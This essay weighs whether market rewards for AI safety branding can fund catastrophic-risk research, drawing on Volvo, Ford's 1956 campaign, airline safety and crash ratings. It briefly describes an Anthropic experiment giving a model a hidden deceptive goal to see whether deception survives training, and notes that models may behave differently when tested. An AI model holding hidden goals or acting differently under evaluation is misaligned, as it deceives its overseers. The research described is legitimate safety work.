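# Whether AI Developers' Safety Branding Can Pay for Catastrophic-Risk Research: The Volvo and Crash-Rating Precedents

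## The claim that the market will reward safe AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They sell access to those models to businesses and individuals, and compete mostly on price and capability. Some also practise safety branding, which means presenting safety or trustworthiness to buyers and investors as a reason to prefer them over competitors. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, does this most openly.

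Whether safety branding pays is partly an ordinary business question. It also matters more widely because the same companies warn that AI could do very large harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and most of the victims would be people who neither bought nor sold it. If customers reward the safer company, competition might, without a law or a donor, fund some of the research to prevent such harm. The car industry offers a hopeful precedent. Volvo marketed its cars as safe for decades, and crash ratings (published scores of how well a car protects people in standard crash tests) let buyers compare cars.

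At a WIRED event in December 2025, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, compared publishing a model's limits and jailbreaks to a carmaker publishing its crash tests, and she described a market that partly regulates itself. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) She made the commercial case at more length in a 2026 interview at Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, she said, and no business asks for a Claude that hallucinates more, meaning one that presents more false statements as fact. Businesses dislike risk and want predictable tools, so "it's actually really good for business to be safe". But she said safety and sales had fit together perfectly only "until pretty recently". Now that capabilities grow so fast, she said, "the tension is about time", because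 the company sometimes needs longer to understand a model's risks than its customers want to wait.

Anthropic has made the same claim to investors. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that the company, in a draft prospectus for its share offering, described reliable, trustworthy and secure AI as a collective responsibility and said it believed "that the market will reward it". In the same draft, Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear. The statements are compatible, since a company can believe in a reward it cannot yet measure, but the second is the more cautious guide to what Anthropic knows.

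Dario Amodei, her brother and the company's chief executive, makes a related argument in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile in Time. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic publicly pledges to hold back models above certain capability levels until it has strong enough safeguards, and rivals then feel pressure to do the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did release similar policies. But rivals might copy a policy to satisfy regulators or their own staff. Such a race could therefore happen even if no customer paid more for safety, so evidence of it is poor evidence that customers will pay.

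### What developers offer as safety

Developers have marketed quite different things as safety. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised fewer hallucinations. It said that with web search on, the model's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, an earlier model. In May 2025, Google called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date, citing better protection against indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Anthropic's example is careful release. In 2026 it withheld what it calls its Mythos-class model from general sale because of the model's potential use in cyberwarfare. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that Anthropic's customers would all have loved to use the model, and that it was "uncomfortable" to tell them they had to wait while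 others patched the security holes.

Hallucination is the easiest safety problem for a customer to check. A law firm can put a few hundred questions to a model, using cases where its own lawyers know the answers, and count the errors. The count will miss false answers that nobody notices, but the test costs little and the firm can repeat it with each new model. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to check. A company with a security team can attack its own installation, and a successful attack shows that the installation is vulnerable. The company learns much less if the attack fails, since a better attacker might succeed later.

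Outsiders have almost no way to check whether a developer releases its models carefully. Customers can see that a model was released late or not at all, but not how dangerous it was, how much the delay reduced the danger, or whether the developer had some other reason to wait, such as a shortage of computing power.

Buyers can still learn something about a company from a delay, because delays are expensive. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Time put the likely cost of that decision to Anthropic in the billions of dollars, and reported that many people in the AI-safety community saw it as a sign that the company put safety before money. A firm that cared only about sales would be very unlikely to do this. But the decision shows the firm's priorities at the time, and is weak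 evidence of how safe its next product will be.

### Product safety and catastrophic-risk research

Much of the disagreement about the market claim arises because the word "safety" covers so many things. When an interviewer at Stanford asked Daniela Amodei what she meant by it, she spoke of "radical responsibility" for the technology and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberwarfare, user wellbeing, child safety, misinformation and election integrity. But when the interviewer asked about revenue, she gave fewer hallucinations and fewer harmful outputs as examples of what business customers want.

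Product safety here means protecting the buyer or user from the product's own failures, such as false answers, leaked data or, in a car, a crash. Catastrophic-risk research is work to prevent very large harms from AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that misaligned systems, which behave in ways people do not intend, could "corrupt institutional decision-making" and cause large-scale harm (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*).

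OpenAI's effort to lower ChatGPT's rate of factual errors is a clear case of product safety, because the person who receives a false answer is usually the one it harms and is often a paying customer.

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from July 2023, describes a clear case of catastrophic-risk research. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, was planning a version of Claude designed to deceive its users. It would have a public goal, something like giving the most helpful harmless answer, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, warned Hubinger not to assume that it would, since training might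 remove naive deception as inefficient. Hubinger answered that a negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the team might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceive. No customer had asked for a deceptive model, and the experiment was worth doing for what it might teach about later, more capable systems, whoever built them.

Resistance to jailbreaks falls between the two. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website wants it to withstand customers who try to make it insult people or reveal account data, because a jailbreak embarrasses the bank. The same weakness might let someone get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic names both as possible misuses in its public prospectus. The victims of these attacks would be strangers to the bank. Work on jailbreak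 resistance is overlapping research, which improves the product and also reduces catastrophic risk, and it is the best support for the market claim.

The overlap is limited because the bank wants to stop the common attacks its customers will try, and has little reason to pay for protection against a patient expert who wants a pathogen. Stricter refusals can also lose a developer sales when the model turns down legitimate work from biologists or security testers. Demand from banks might therefore fund the basic methods of jailbreak resistance but leave the last and hardest part of the work without a customer. This limit matters for Amodei's comparison of jailbreaks, among other things, to crash tests, because an ordinary crash test measures what happens to the people in the car, while a jailbreak report also concerns people far removed from the model's users.

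### Hidden quality, external harm and public goods

Economists classify a product's qualities by when the buyer can judge them. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson separated qualities that buyers can inspect before paying from those they discover only in use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, and so never learns whether the operation was worth the fee.

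Customers can check a model's price and speed before buying it, and a firm can learn the model's error rate on its own documents by using it. Whether the model would help a determined stranger build a weapon, or resist being switched off in some rare situation, is a credence quality for nearly every customer. They can't verify it even after using the model, because a safe model and an unsafe one give the same service until the situation arises.

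George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that trade can stop when buyers cannot observe quality. Suppose used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, but only the owner knows *x*. At a price *p* of 2 or less, owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average car on sale has quality *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, who therefore won't pay *p*. At a price above 2, every car is on sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold at any price, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

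Careful AI developers face the same problem as careful sellers of used cars, although buyers of AI models can observe much about what they are buying. If two developers both claim to be safe and one has spent heavily on safety that buyers cannot see, buyers will pay both the same, and the careful developer will have higher costs.

Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. A brand gives the seller a reason to maintain quality, because disappointed buyers can avoid that brand next time. Safety branding could plausibly work this way for hallucinations, which disappoint users often but in small ways. It works badly for catastrophes, which are rare and may leave no buyers able to switch to another seller.

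AI is worse than Akerlof's market in one respect. His sellers know the quality of what they are selling, but an AI developer may not know how safe its model is, so even full honesty would not give buyers that information. Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus that a model's awareness that it is being tested puts a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Wang and Soni reported. In the public version, it added that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

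Perfect information would not be enough either, because of external harm, which falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. A customer who knew every risk would still weigh mainly the losses it expected to bear itself. David Hsu of the Wharton School, who specializes in technology and entrepreneurship, makes a similar point about investors in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. He says Anthropic is asking them to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety, with possible consequences for society at large. Chakravorti (2026) sees the same bias in the company's disclosure, complaining in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company wrote at length about what could go wrong for shareholders and said little about the risks to everyone else. That is roughly what one would expect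 of a prospectus, whose readers are deciding whether to buy shares.

Much catastrophic-risk research is also a public good, a benefit that everyone receives whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a research project costs $1 billion and spares each of 8 billion people an expected loss of $10. It is worth $80 billion to the world, but a customer gains the same $10 whether they buy from the developer that funds it or from a cheaper rival. Self-interest therefore gives the customer no reason to pay more, however well they understand the research. Some customers may still pay more out of conscience, and a developer can keep part of the benefit for its own product by not publishing the research.

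### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that safety branding can pay for catastrophic-risk research comes apart into five premises:

1. Buyers prefer safer AI products.
2. They can tell which products are safer.
3. They act on the difference, by paying more or by switching supplier.
4. The resulting income reaches catastrophic-risk research.
5. Investors accept what the research, and the delays that go with it, cost them.

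The argument doesn't require buyers to care about catastrophe. A bank might choose Claude because it makes fewer mistakes, and Anthropic might spend the profit on experiments with deceptive models. Commercial and catastrophic-risk research could also overlap, so that when the bank pays for jailbreak resistance, the rest of the world gets some protection too. But evidence that customers like accurate answers doesn't by itself show that they are paying to keep AI under control.

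It is hard to deny that buyers prefer safer products when safety means fewer false answers. This preference may also help sales. According to Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business. The premise that buyers prefer safer products would be false if buyers, offered two equally capable models at the same price, were indifferent to the safeguards or chose the model with fewer of them because it refused less often. Buyers could easily value fewer hallucinations but not protection against misuse.

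One could test whether buyers can tell which product is safer by comparing their opinions with the findings of an outside evaluator, a body independent of the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. If businesses ranked developers differently from competent testers, the businesses would be responding to the brand. This comparison is harder for credence qualities. If models behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, the evaluator may have no reliable ranking against which to compare buyers' opinions.

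Sales are better evidence than surveys of whether buyers act on safety, since people can say they value it without buying accordingly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But its models also became much more capable over that period, so the growth alone can't show whether buyers were rewarding safety or capability. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic described customer usage, and hence revenue, as driven by new models, which points to capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly links slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical quality. A better test would be an event, such as a serious incident or a bad audit,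 that changed a developer's safety reputation but not its models. If customers stayed after several such events, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that the market will reward safe AI.

Suppose that they do pay. The extra money then has to survive several divisions, and one can write the amount that arrives as a product:

*catastrophic-risk funding = extra income from safety × share spent on research × share of that on safety × share of that on catastrophic risk*

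If any factor is close to zero, so is the whole. Wang and Soni found that the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, and that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. The premise would fail if revenue multiplied while catastrophic-risk research stayed flat, or if all the growth in safety budgets went to product safety. A developer might also earn its money from capability alone and spend some of it on catastrophic-risk research because its founders believe in the work. That would be good for the research, but the market would have rewarded capability rather than safety.

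The last premise concerns investors. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and makes things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff" (Fortune, 2026). If safety were simply profitable, it would relieve that pressure. His remark is easiest to reconcile with his sister's if the safety work that customers notice pays for itself and some of the rest does not. The Indian Express reports one commercial cost of safety from the public prospectus: Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was outrunning the company's supply of computing power.

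Investors might accept costs like these because they expect a return on them, or because they have no power to refuse. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special share that gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Shareholders who dislike a delay can be outvoted, but they can also sell, and a developer that needs more capital has to care about its share price. If share prices fell after safety delays and later delays were shorter, that would be strong evidence against the premise. So would a company learning to keep quiet about its sacrifices, and thezvi already sees the prospectus as an example of this. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness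 to pay real costs for safety, to sound to investors as much as possible like a normal company.

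## Selling safety: Volvo, Ford and the airlines

Volvo built its reputation on safety. Ford advertised safety for a few months in 1955 and 1956 and then gave up, and airlines have mostly avoided the subject since the 1930s. The safety these companies could offer was largely product safety, which protects the customer. That should make them easier cases for the market claim than AI is, because customers who won't pay for their own protection are unlikely to pay to protect strangers.

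### Volvo's belt and its accident research

In 1958 Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, he took charge of the company's safety department a year later and helped design and manage its accident-investigation teams. The few seat belts then on sale crossed either the hips or the chest. Bohlin (1977), in *Fifteen years with the three point safety belt*, recalled that Volvo's crash investigations had shown that people wearing the chest belt could still be thrown from the car when a door came open. His own belt held both the hips and the chest, with straps that met in a V low beside the seat. Volvo made it standard in the front seats of cars for Sweden and some other markets in 1959, and for the United States in 1963.

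Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* states that the company immediately opened the belt's patent to all carmakers, and Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* credits that decision with saving over a million lives. Both are the company's own accounts. Volvo may also have given up less than it seems, because the patent was not strong. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office was unsure whether to grant it, since another type of three-point belt already existed. A rival might have copied the older design or challenged the patent in court.

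When Volvo gave away its seat belt patent, it kept its engineers, its crash records and the credit for the invention. Other companies could copy the belt quickly, but they could not so easily match Volvo's years of investigating accidents. Volvo still tells customers about the patent more than sixty years later. Giving away a safety invention can therefore be good marketing, at least when the invention is finished, cheap to make and easy to associate with the giver.

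The accident research was a longer commitment. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) reported that the belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90%, depending on crash speed and injury type. No belted occupant died in a crash below 60 mph. Unbelted occupants died at all speeds, including some at as little as 12 mph, according to *Value of Belts*, a newspaper report on the study. Of the 42,813 people in the crashes, 2,445 were injured or killed, and 360 of those were wearing belts.

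Bohlin also found that people used only 26% of the belts in the cars. If that means about 26% of occupants wore one, then roughly 3% of belted occupants were harmed, compared with 7% of the others, so belt wearers ran about half the risk. This comparison is crude because belt use rose with age, and older people may have driven differently.

Nearly all these cars had belts, but most people did not bother to fasten them, so Volvo would probably have sold far fewer belts if it had waited for customers to ask for them. Because Volvo fitted them as standard, a buyer who trusted the company got the belt without having to think about it. A safety brand can work as a kind of delegation, in which customers pay for a general promise and leave the engineers to decide what it requires. This supports the market claim, because a trusted company could spend money on protection that its customers never asked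 for and might not notice.

Volvo kept spending on safety research. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, 1973) followed up the 1967 study with about twelve months of data on accidents involving Volvos in Sweden, and looked at retractable belts and head restraints as well as ordinary belts. Such research has no immediate buyer, but it helps the company improve its next car. It is hard to tell how much of it the brand paid for. The later studies are better candidates for brand-funded work than the belt itself, which came earlier and is largely what Volvo's reputation rests on.

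They were also mostly about the people inside the car. Exceptions include Volvo's later airbag for pedestrians and the top speed of 180 km/h (112 mph) it has set for all its new cars since 2020. Volvo Cars' *Safety is in our DNA* presents the speed limit as a way to make roads safer for everyone. The limit probably cost Volvo little, because few of its customers would often have driven faster than that.

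Despite its reputation for safety, Volvo sells only about one in every hundred new cars worldwide. This suggests that a safety brand can support a modest company for decades without drawing most buyers away from its competitors. It doesn't prove that other buyers were indifferent to safety, since many could not afford a Volvo and rival cars became safer too.

### The monster truck

A company with a reputation for safety also has a reason to exaggerate how safe its products are. In 1990 Volvo ran print and television advertisements in which Bear Foot, a six-ton monster truck, drove over a row of cars and flattened all except the Volvo. Time reported that the truck had at first crushed the Volvo too, during filming in front of 400 hired spectators in Austin, Texas. The Volvo that survived had steel posts welded to its chassis. The other cars had their roof pillars removed so that they would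 collapse easily, according to Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990).

Volvo said that its advertising agency and the production company had modified the cars, and that it had learned of this only about a week earlier. It also said the advertisement dramatized a real event in Vermont in 1988. Jim Mattox, the attorney general of Texas, replied that labeling the advertisement a dramatization would not have made it lawful in his state. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, then obtained $150,000 each from Volvo and the advertising agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo, Agency Fined $150,000 Each for TV Ad* (1991) noted that the commission had never before made an advertising agency pay for a deceptive advertisement.

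Television viewers could not have spotted the steel posts. They would have learned little even from an honest version, since monster trucks cause very few road deaths. Bohlin's study of 28,000 accidents was far better evidence of how well a Volvo protected its driver, but a commercial about it would have been dull. Advertising favours safety features that look impressive, and these may not be the ones that prevent the most deaths.

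The affair also threatened Volvo's reputation for safety without changing its cars, so it is close to a natural test of the market claim. Within about a month of the penalty, Volvo was back on network television with another crash commercial. The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return* describes a car hitting a metal wall and a second car ramming it from behind, while the passenger compartment stays intact. This time the company and its new agency took elaborate precautions to keep the demonstration honest. Volvo evidently still expected safety to sell. Testing whether it was right would require comparing its sales before and after the scandal, and separating the scandal's effect from everything else that affected car sales in 1990 and 1991.

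### Ford's 1956 campaign

Decades earlier, Ford had tried to sell safety to the mass market. Its campaign for the 1956 models was the work of Robert McNamara, then a Ford vice-president and later US secretary of defense. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly under the driver's weight, and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional, and cost $25 together or $16 for the padding alone.

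Ford was too unsure of demand to make seat belts standard. A belt cost about $5 to supply, so putting five in each of the 1.5 million cars Ford hoped to sell would have cost $37.5 million. But Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and reserved a third of that for safety. In one live television demonstration, a crane lifted a car off the ground by its seat belt.

The campaign was over within a year. Chevrolet, a division of General Motors (GM), pulled ahead in sales around the end of 1955, and in late January Ford's top managers told the public relations department to return to styling and performance. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* attributes this verdict to Henry Ford II, the head of the company: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." The Henry Ford museum's note *1956 Ford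 Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records that many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

The sales figures give that conclusion very little support. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while the market as a whole shrank. (Ronan gives two incompatible figures for the decline, about 15% in units built and 26.6% in factory sales, so the market shares are a safer guide than the totals.) The Mac's Motor City Garage article *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet.

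Ronan argues the opposite, that safety sold well. By Ford's count, buyers ordered padding with 45% of its 1956 cars, and one buyer in seven ordered belts. By comparison, power steering had reached only 4% in its first year and tinted glass 6%. Belt orders may understate demand. McNamara told Congress that buckle makers were used to supplying the aircraft industry with about 50 a month, and that Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day and couldn't keep its dealers in stock. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold an extra 200,000 cars.

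Much of this evidence comes from Ford or from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and both had a case to make. Nobody can check the figure of 200,000 cars. By another count that Ronan cites, 11.2% of Fords had belts, and even on the higher figure, six in seven buyers went without them. Ford's market share rose slightly in 1956, but it rose more in 1957, to 30.4%, after the company had gone back to selling style and speed. That makes it harder to credit the 1956 gain to safety.

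The evidence suggests that the campaign made little difference to Ford's total sales, and that a minority of buyers cared enough about safety to pay for it. In a questionnaire that McNamara released in 1957, 14% of buyers of the 1956 Ford called safety their most important reason for choosing it, about the same proportion as ordered seat belts. A minority of that size might be enough for a company like Volvo, but Ford needed to appeal to more than a quarter of all American car buyers, so the campaign was easy to mistake for a failure.

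The campaign influenced Ford's competitors within weeks. GM had planned not to offer seat belts, but by late autumn 1955 it was selling them as an option. This resembles the "race to the top" that Dario Amodei hopes for in AI. GM also seems to have tried to stop the competition. According to Nader, whose account Ronan relies on here, a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object that talk of collisions would discourage driving in general. Whether or not the call influenced Ford, competition on safety weakened considerably once Ford stopped promoting it.

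The sudden demand for seat belts drew a rush of companies into the business, and their number grew from about 8 to 125. When Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, bought 39 brands in early 1956, two-thirds fell short of minimum standards. Buckles broke, stitching tore and brackets ruptured. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as optional equipment. Customers could not judge a belt's strength by looking at it, and the industry had no common standard, partly because the carmakers' association, under GM's influence, had opposed work on one. Many of the people Ford had persuaded to want belts then bought bad ones. This is Akerlof's problem again, except that the trade in poor products flourished instead of collapsing.

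Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed the adoption of belts by ten years and caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That number is almost certainly too high, though even a small fraction of it would be a great many deaths. It comes from Ford's forecast that belts in every vehicle would halve the 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, but belts protect only people who wear them. Volvo's study, ten years later, found that three-quarters of belts went unused.

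### Why airlines keep quiet

Airlines hardly ever compare their safety records with their rivals' in public, though they would seem to have more to gain from a safety brand than carmakers, because passengers are more afraid. *Competition on the Basis of Safety*, by Savage, a transport economist at Northwestern University, cites a survey in which commercial aviation aroused the most dread of 30 common risks, well ahead of handguns and motorcycles. Savage finds the lack of safety comparisons odd in theory. If one airline were known to be safer and more expensive and another cheaper and less safe, each would attract different passengers, and they could avoid a price war.

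He sets the choice out as follows. A passenger's benefit from a flight is

*U = v − θ(1 − S) − p*

where *v* is the value of the trip, 1 − *S* the chance of a crash, *θ* the harm that the passenger attaches to being in one, in money, and *p* the fare. With two airlines that differ only in safety and price, the safer one is worth the extra money to anyone for whom

*θ > (difference in fare) ÷ (difference in the chance of a crash).*

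Suppose the safer of two airlines charges $10 more and its chance of a crash is lower by one in ten million. A rational passenger should take the cheaper flight unless they put the harm of a crash at $100 million or more ($10 divided by one in ten million). When the risk is already tiny, even well-informed customers will pay very little to reduce it further.

Real passengers aren't well informed. Crashes are so rare that an airline's record is little guide to its present safety, and many have freak causes that make it unclear whether the airline was to blame. Passengers can't inspect maintenance or training, and Savage writes that even professionals don't know exactly how much safety each produces. People may recognise a notoriously bad airline, but they can't rank the respectable ones. A careful airline therefore has the same trouble as Akerlof's careful sellers. An airline that quietly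 cut its maintenance might charge normal fares for years before its crash rate visibly rose.

Talking about safety might also frighten customers away from flying. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes the historian Richard Popp's research on early airline advertising. By the 1930s, unwritten rules kept mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of advertisements, since any of them might make readers think of a crash. In the 1980s, however, Pan Am advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn told Fortune that the bombing persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe". Savage says that airlines that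 want to hint at safety do so indirectly, for example by praising their experienced mechanics.

### What a crash costs an airline

Even without advertising, customers could still enforce safety by deserting airlines that crash. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident, but an airline can't insure itself against losing passengers, so this loss might discipline it where the direct costs do not. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) examined nearly all the fatal accidents of US airlines between 1960 and 1985, comparing the traffic each airline carried with an estimate of what it would have carried without the accident. It found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and weak signs of one afterward. Savage, summarizing the results, puts the loss at 10 to 15% of a single month's demand,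 but adds that this may be too low, since an airline may cut its fares to win people back after a crash.

Borenstein and Zimmerman also examined share prices. In this kind of study, researchers compare an airline's share price after a crash with the price they would expect from the movement of the overall market, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of the damage. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report that the average loss in Borenstein and Zimmerman's study was $4.5 million, while the lost bookings of an average-sized jet airline came to about $40 million. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an empty seat costs an airline nearly as much to fly as a full one, so most of the lost revenue should have been lost profit. Perhaps the fall in bookings was smaller than estimated, or investors underrated it. Borenstein and Zimmerman judged the loss to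 shareholders quite small next to the accident's total cost to society. At $4.5 million, a crash that killed 100 people would cost shareholders $45,000 per death.

Other studies mostly find a modest penalty as well. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues) describes the profit declines found in Mitchell and Maloney's *Crisis in the Cockpit* (1989) in much the same terms as those found by Borenstein and Zimmerman. It also cites a study of 138 disasters between 1962 and 2003, in which the airline's shares fell by an average of 2.8% within one trading day. In the paper's own data, covering 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019, share prices swung sharply after a crash and settled within sixty days.

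In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, Chalk (1987) found that aircraft manufacturers also lost money, an average of $21.3 million, when a fatal crash cast doubt on the aircraft's structure. He concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not account for the whole loss. This is better evidence for market discipline. A larger penalty for manufacturers than for airlines makes sense, because a structural fault bears on the safety of every aircraft of the same type, whereas a single crash may reveal little about the airline's other flights.

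A large financial penalty can also fail to encourage safety. Scheraga and Ornstein argue in *Market forces and airline safety* that airline shares move a lot after accidents because traders treat them as short-term investments, and that these movements give managers no direct reason to operate more safely.

### Why rivals share safety data

An air crash can hurt the airline's competitors as well, whereas in most industries a company gains when a competitor fails. Savage cites a study of Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, in which an airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average, and the other airlines temporarily lost about 5%. If ten rivals, each the same size as the airline that crashed, all lost 5% for as long as it lost 22%, together they would lose more than twice as much as it did. They would therefore have a strong interest in preventing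 its next accident, and in sharing any warning that might help.

This helps explain why airlines cooperate on safety while they compete on fares and routes. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of dangerous incidents from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and publishes them without names. Airlines also pool data from their flights through a programme with the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Sharing loses them little business, because none of them was using its safety record to attract passengers. If passengers could tell which airline was safest and paid extra to fly with it, that airline would have a reason to keep its methods secret.

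The evidence that fear spreads between airlines is mixed, however. Akyildirim and colleagues cite a 1987 study that found no effect on the rest of the industry, and a 2013 study in which rivals' shares fell after large disasters and rose somewhat after small accidents. If the later study is right, airlines have a financial interest in preventing one another's worst crashes but may profit from minor accidents. AI developers might have similar incentives, competing to reduce hallucinations but cooperating to prevent disasters that could turn the public or governments against all of them. The industry as a group would then have a commercial reason to fund some catastrophic-risk research, even though no single customer would pay for it. That reason would be only as strong as the expected backlash, and it would not extend to harm that nobody could trace to AI.

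### Should AI developers keep quiet too?

Gioino thinks Anthropic has made a mistake that airlines learned to avoid, because presenting itself as the safe AI company implies that AI is unsafe. She points to polls in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, and more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust it only rarely or sometimes. She also describes an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he took it for satire at first. Dario Amodei has rejected the general charge. He argued in a post on X that the public is negative about AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because of warnings from him or other chief executives.

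The polls can't settle this, because people might distrust AI even if Anthropic had never advertised. They may fear for their jobs, or have caught AI making mistakes. Gioino also concedes that the warnings have worked on engineers, safety researchers, investors and corporate buyers, who take them as a sign of diligence. That is a large concession, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Airlines depend on the general public, and a nervous passenger can stay at home. A bank choosing between AI models has specialists to read a safety report, and may think worse of a supplier that doesn't publish one.

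Her advice is most plausible for television advertising. Tombstones don't show viewers whether Claude is safer than its rivals, and may well make them dread the whole technology. But it would be dangerous for developers to withhold what they know about their models. If a developer has found that a model can help with cyberattacks, the people who run hospitals and power stations need to know, however bad it is for sales. By Nader's account, GM's complaint to Ford was very close to Gioino's argument that talk of danger makes the product harder for everyone to sell. In that case the danger was real, and a partial remedy was already on sale for a few dollars.

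Airlines avoid talking about safety only in their marketing. They have to demonstrate the seat belts and point out the exits before every flight, regulators set minimum standards for them, and governments investigate their crashes. Passengers do not have to think about safety because so many other people are required to. Frontier AI developers work under much lighter rules, so if they stopped talking about safety, fewer people would be able to notice what they had left out.

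Gioino's advice also weakens the market claim, because customers can't reward a safety difference that nobody tells them about. If AI developers are right to follow the airlines, they will have to fund catastrophic-risk research for some reason other than attracting buyers who want the safer model, such as regulation, their founders' convictions or the industry's shared fear of a disaster.

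## What crash ratings made carmakers improve

In 1979, the US government began crashing new cars into a wall and publishing the results, so carmakers could no longer keep quiet about crashes. Daniela Amodei's comparison was with carmakers that publish their own crash tests, but the ratings that changed car design came from outside the car industry.

Buyers can hardly judge crash protection for themselves. Most drivers never have a serious crash, and those who do can't tell how they would have fared in another car. Even a model's record of deaths can mislead. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994), a study for the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that among cars of the late 1980s, the Volvo 740 and 760 had 60 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Chevrolet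 Corvette had 520. Kahane attributed most of this gap to the drivers. The Chevrolet Nova and the Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's death rate was over a third higher after adjusting for the drivers' age and sex and the size of the car. A brand known for safety may therefore attract careful drivers, who make its cars look safer than they are.

Crash tests compare cars without the effect of who is driving them. Testers crash every model in the same way, with the same dummies, and turn the measurements into a grade. Buyers can then check crash protection they couldn't otherwise see, almost as easily as the price, before they pay. A careful carmaker can also prove that its work was worth the money.

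### One test, step by step

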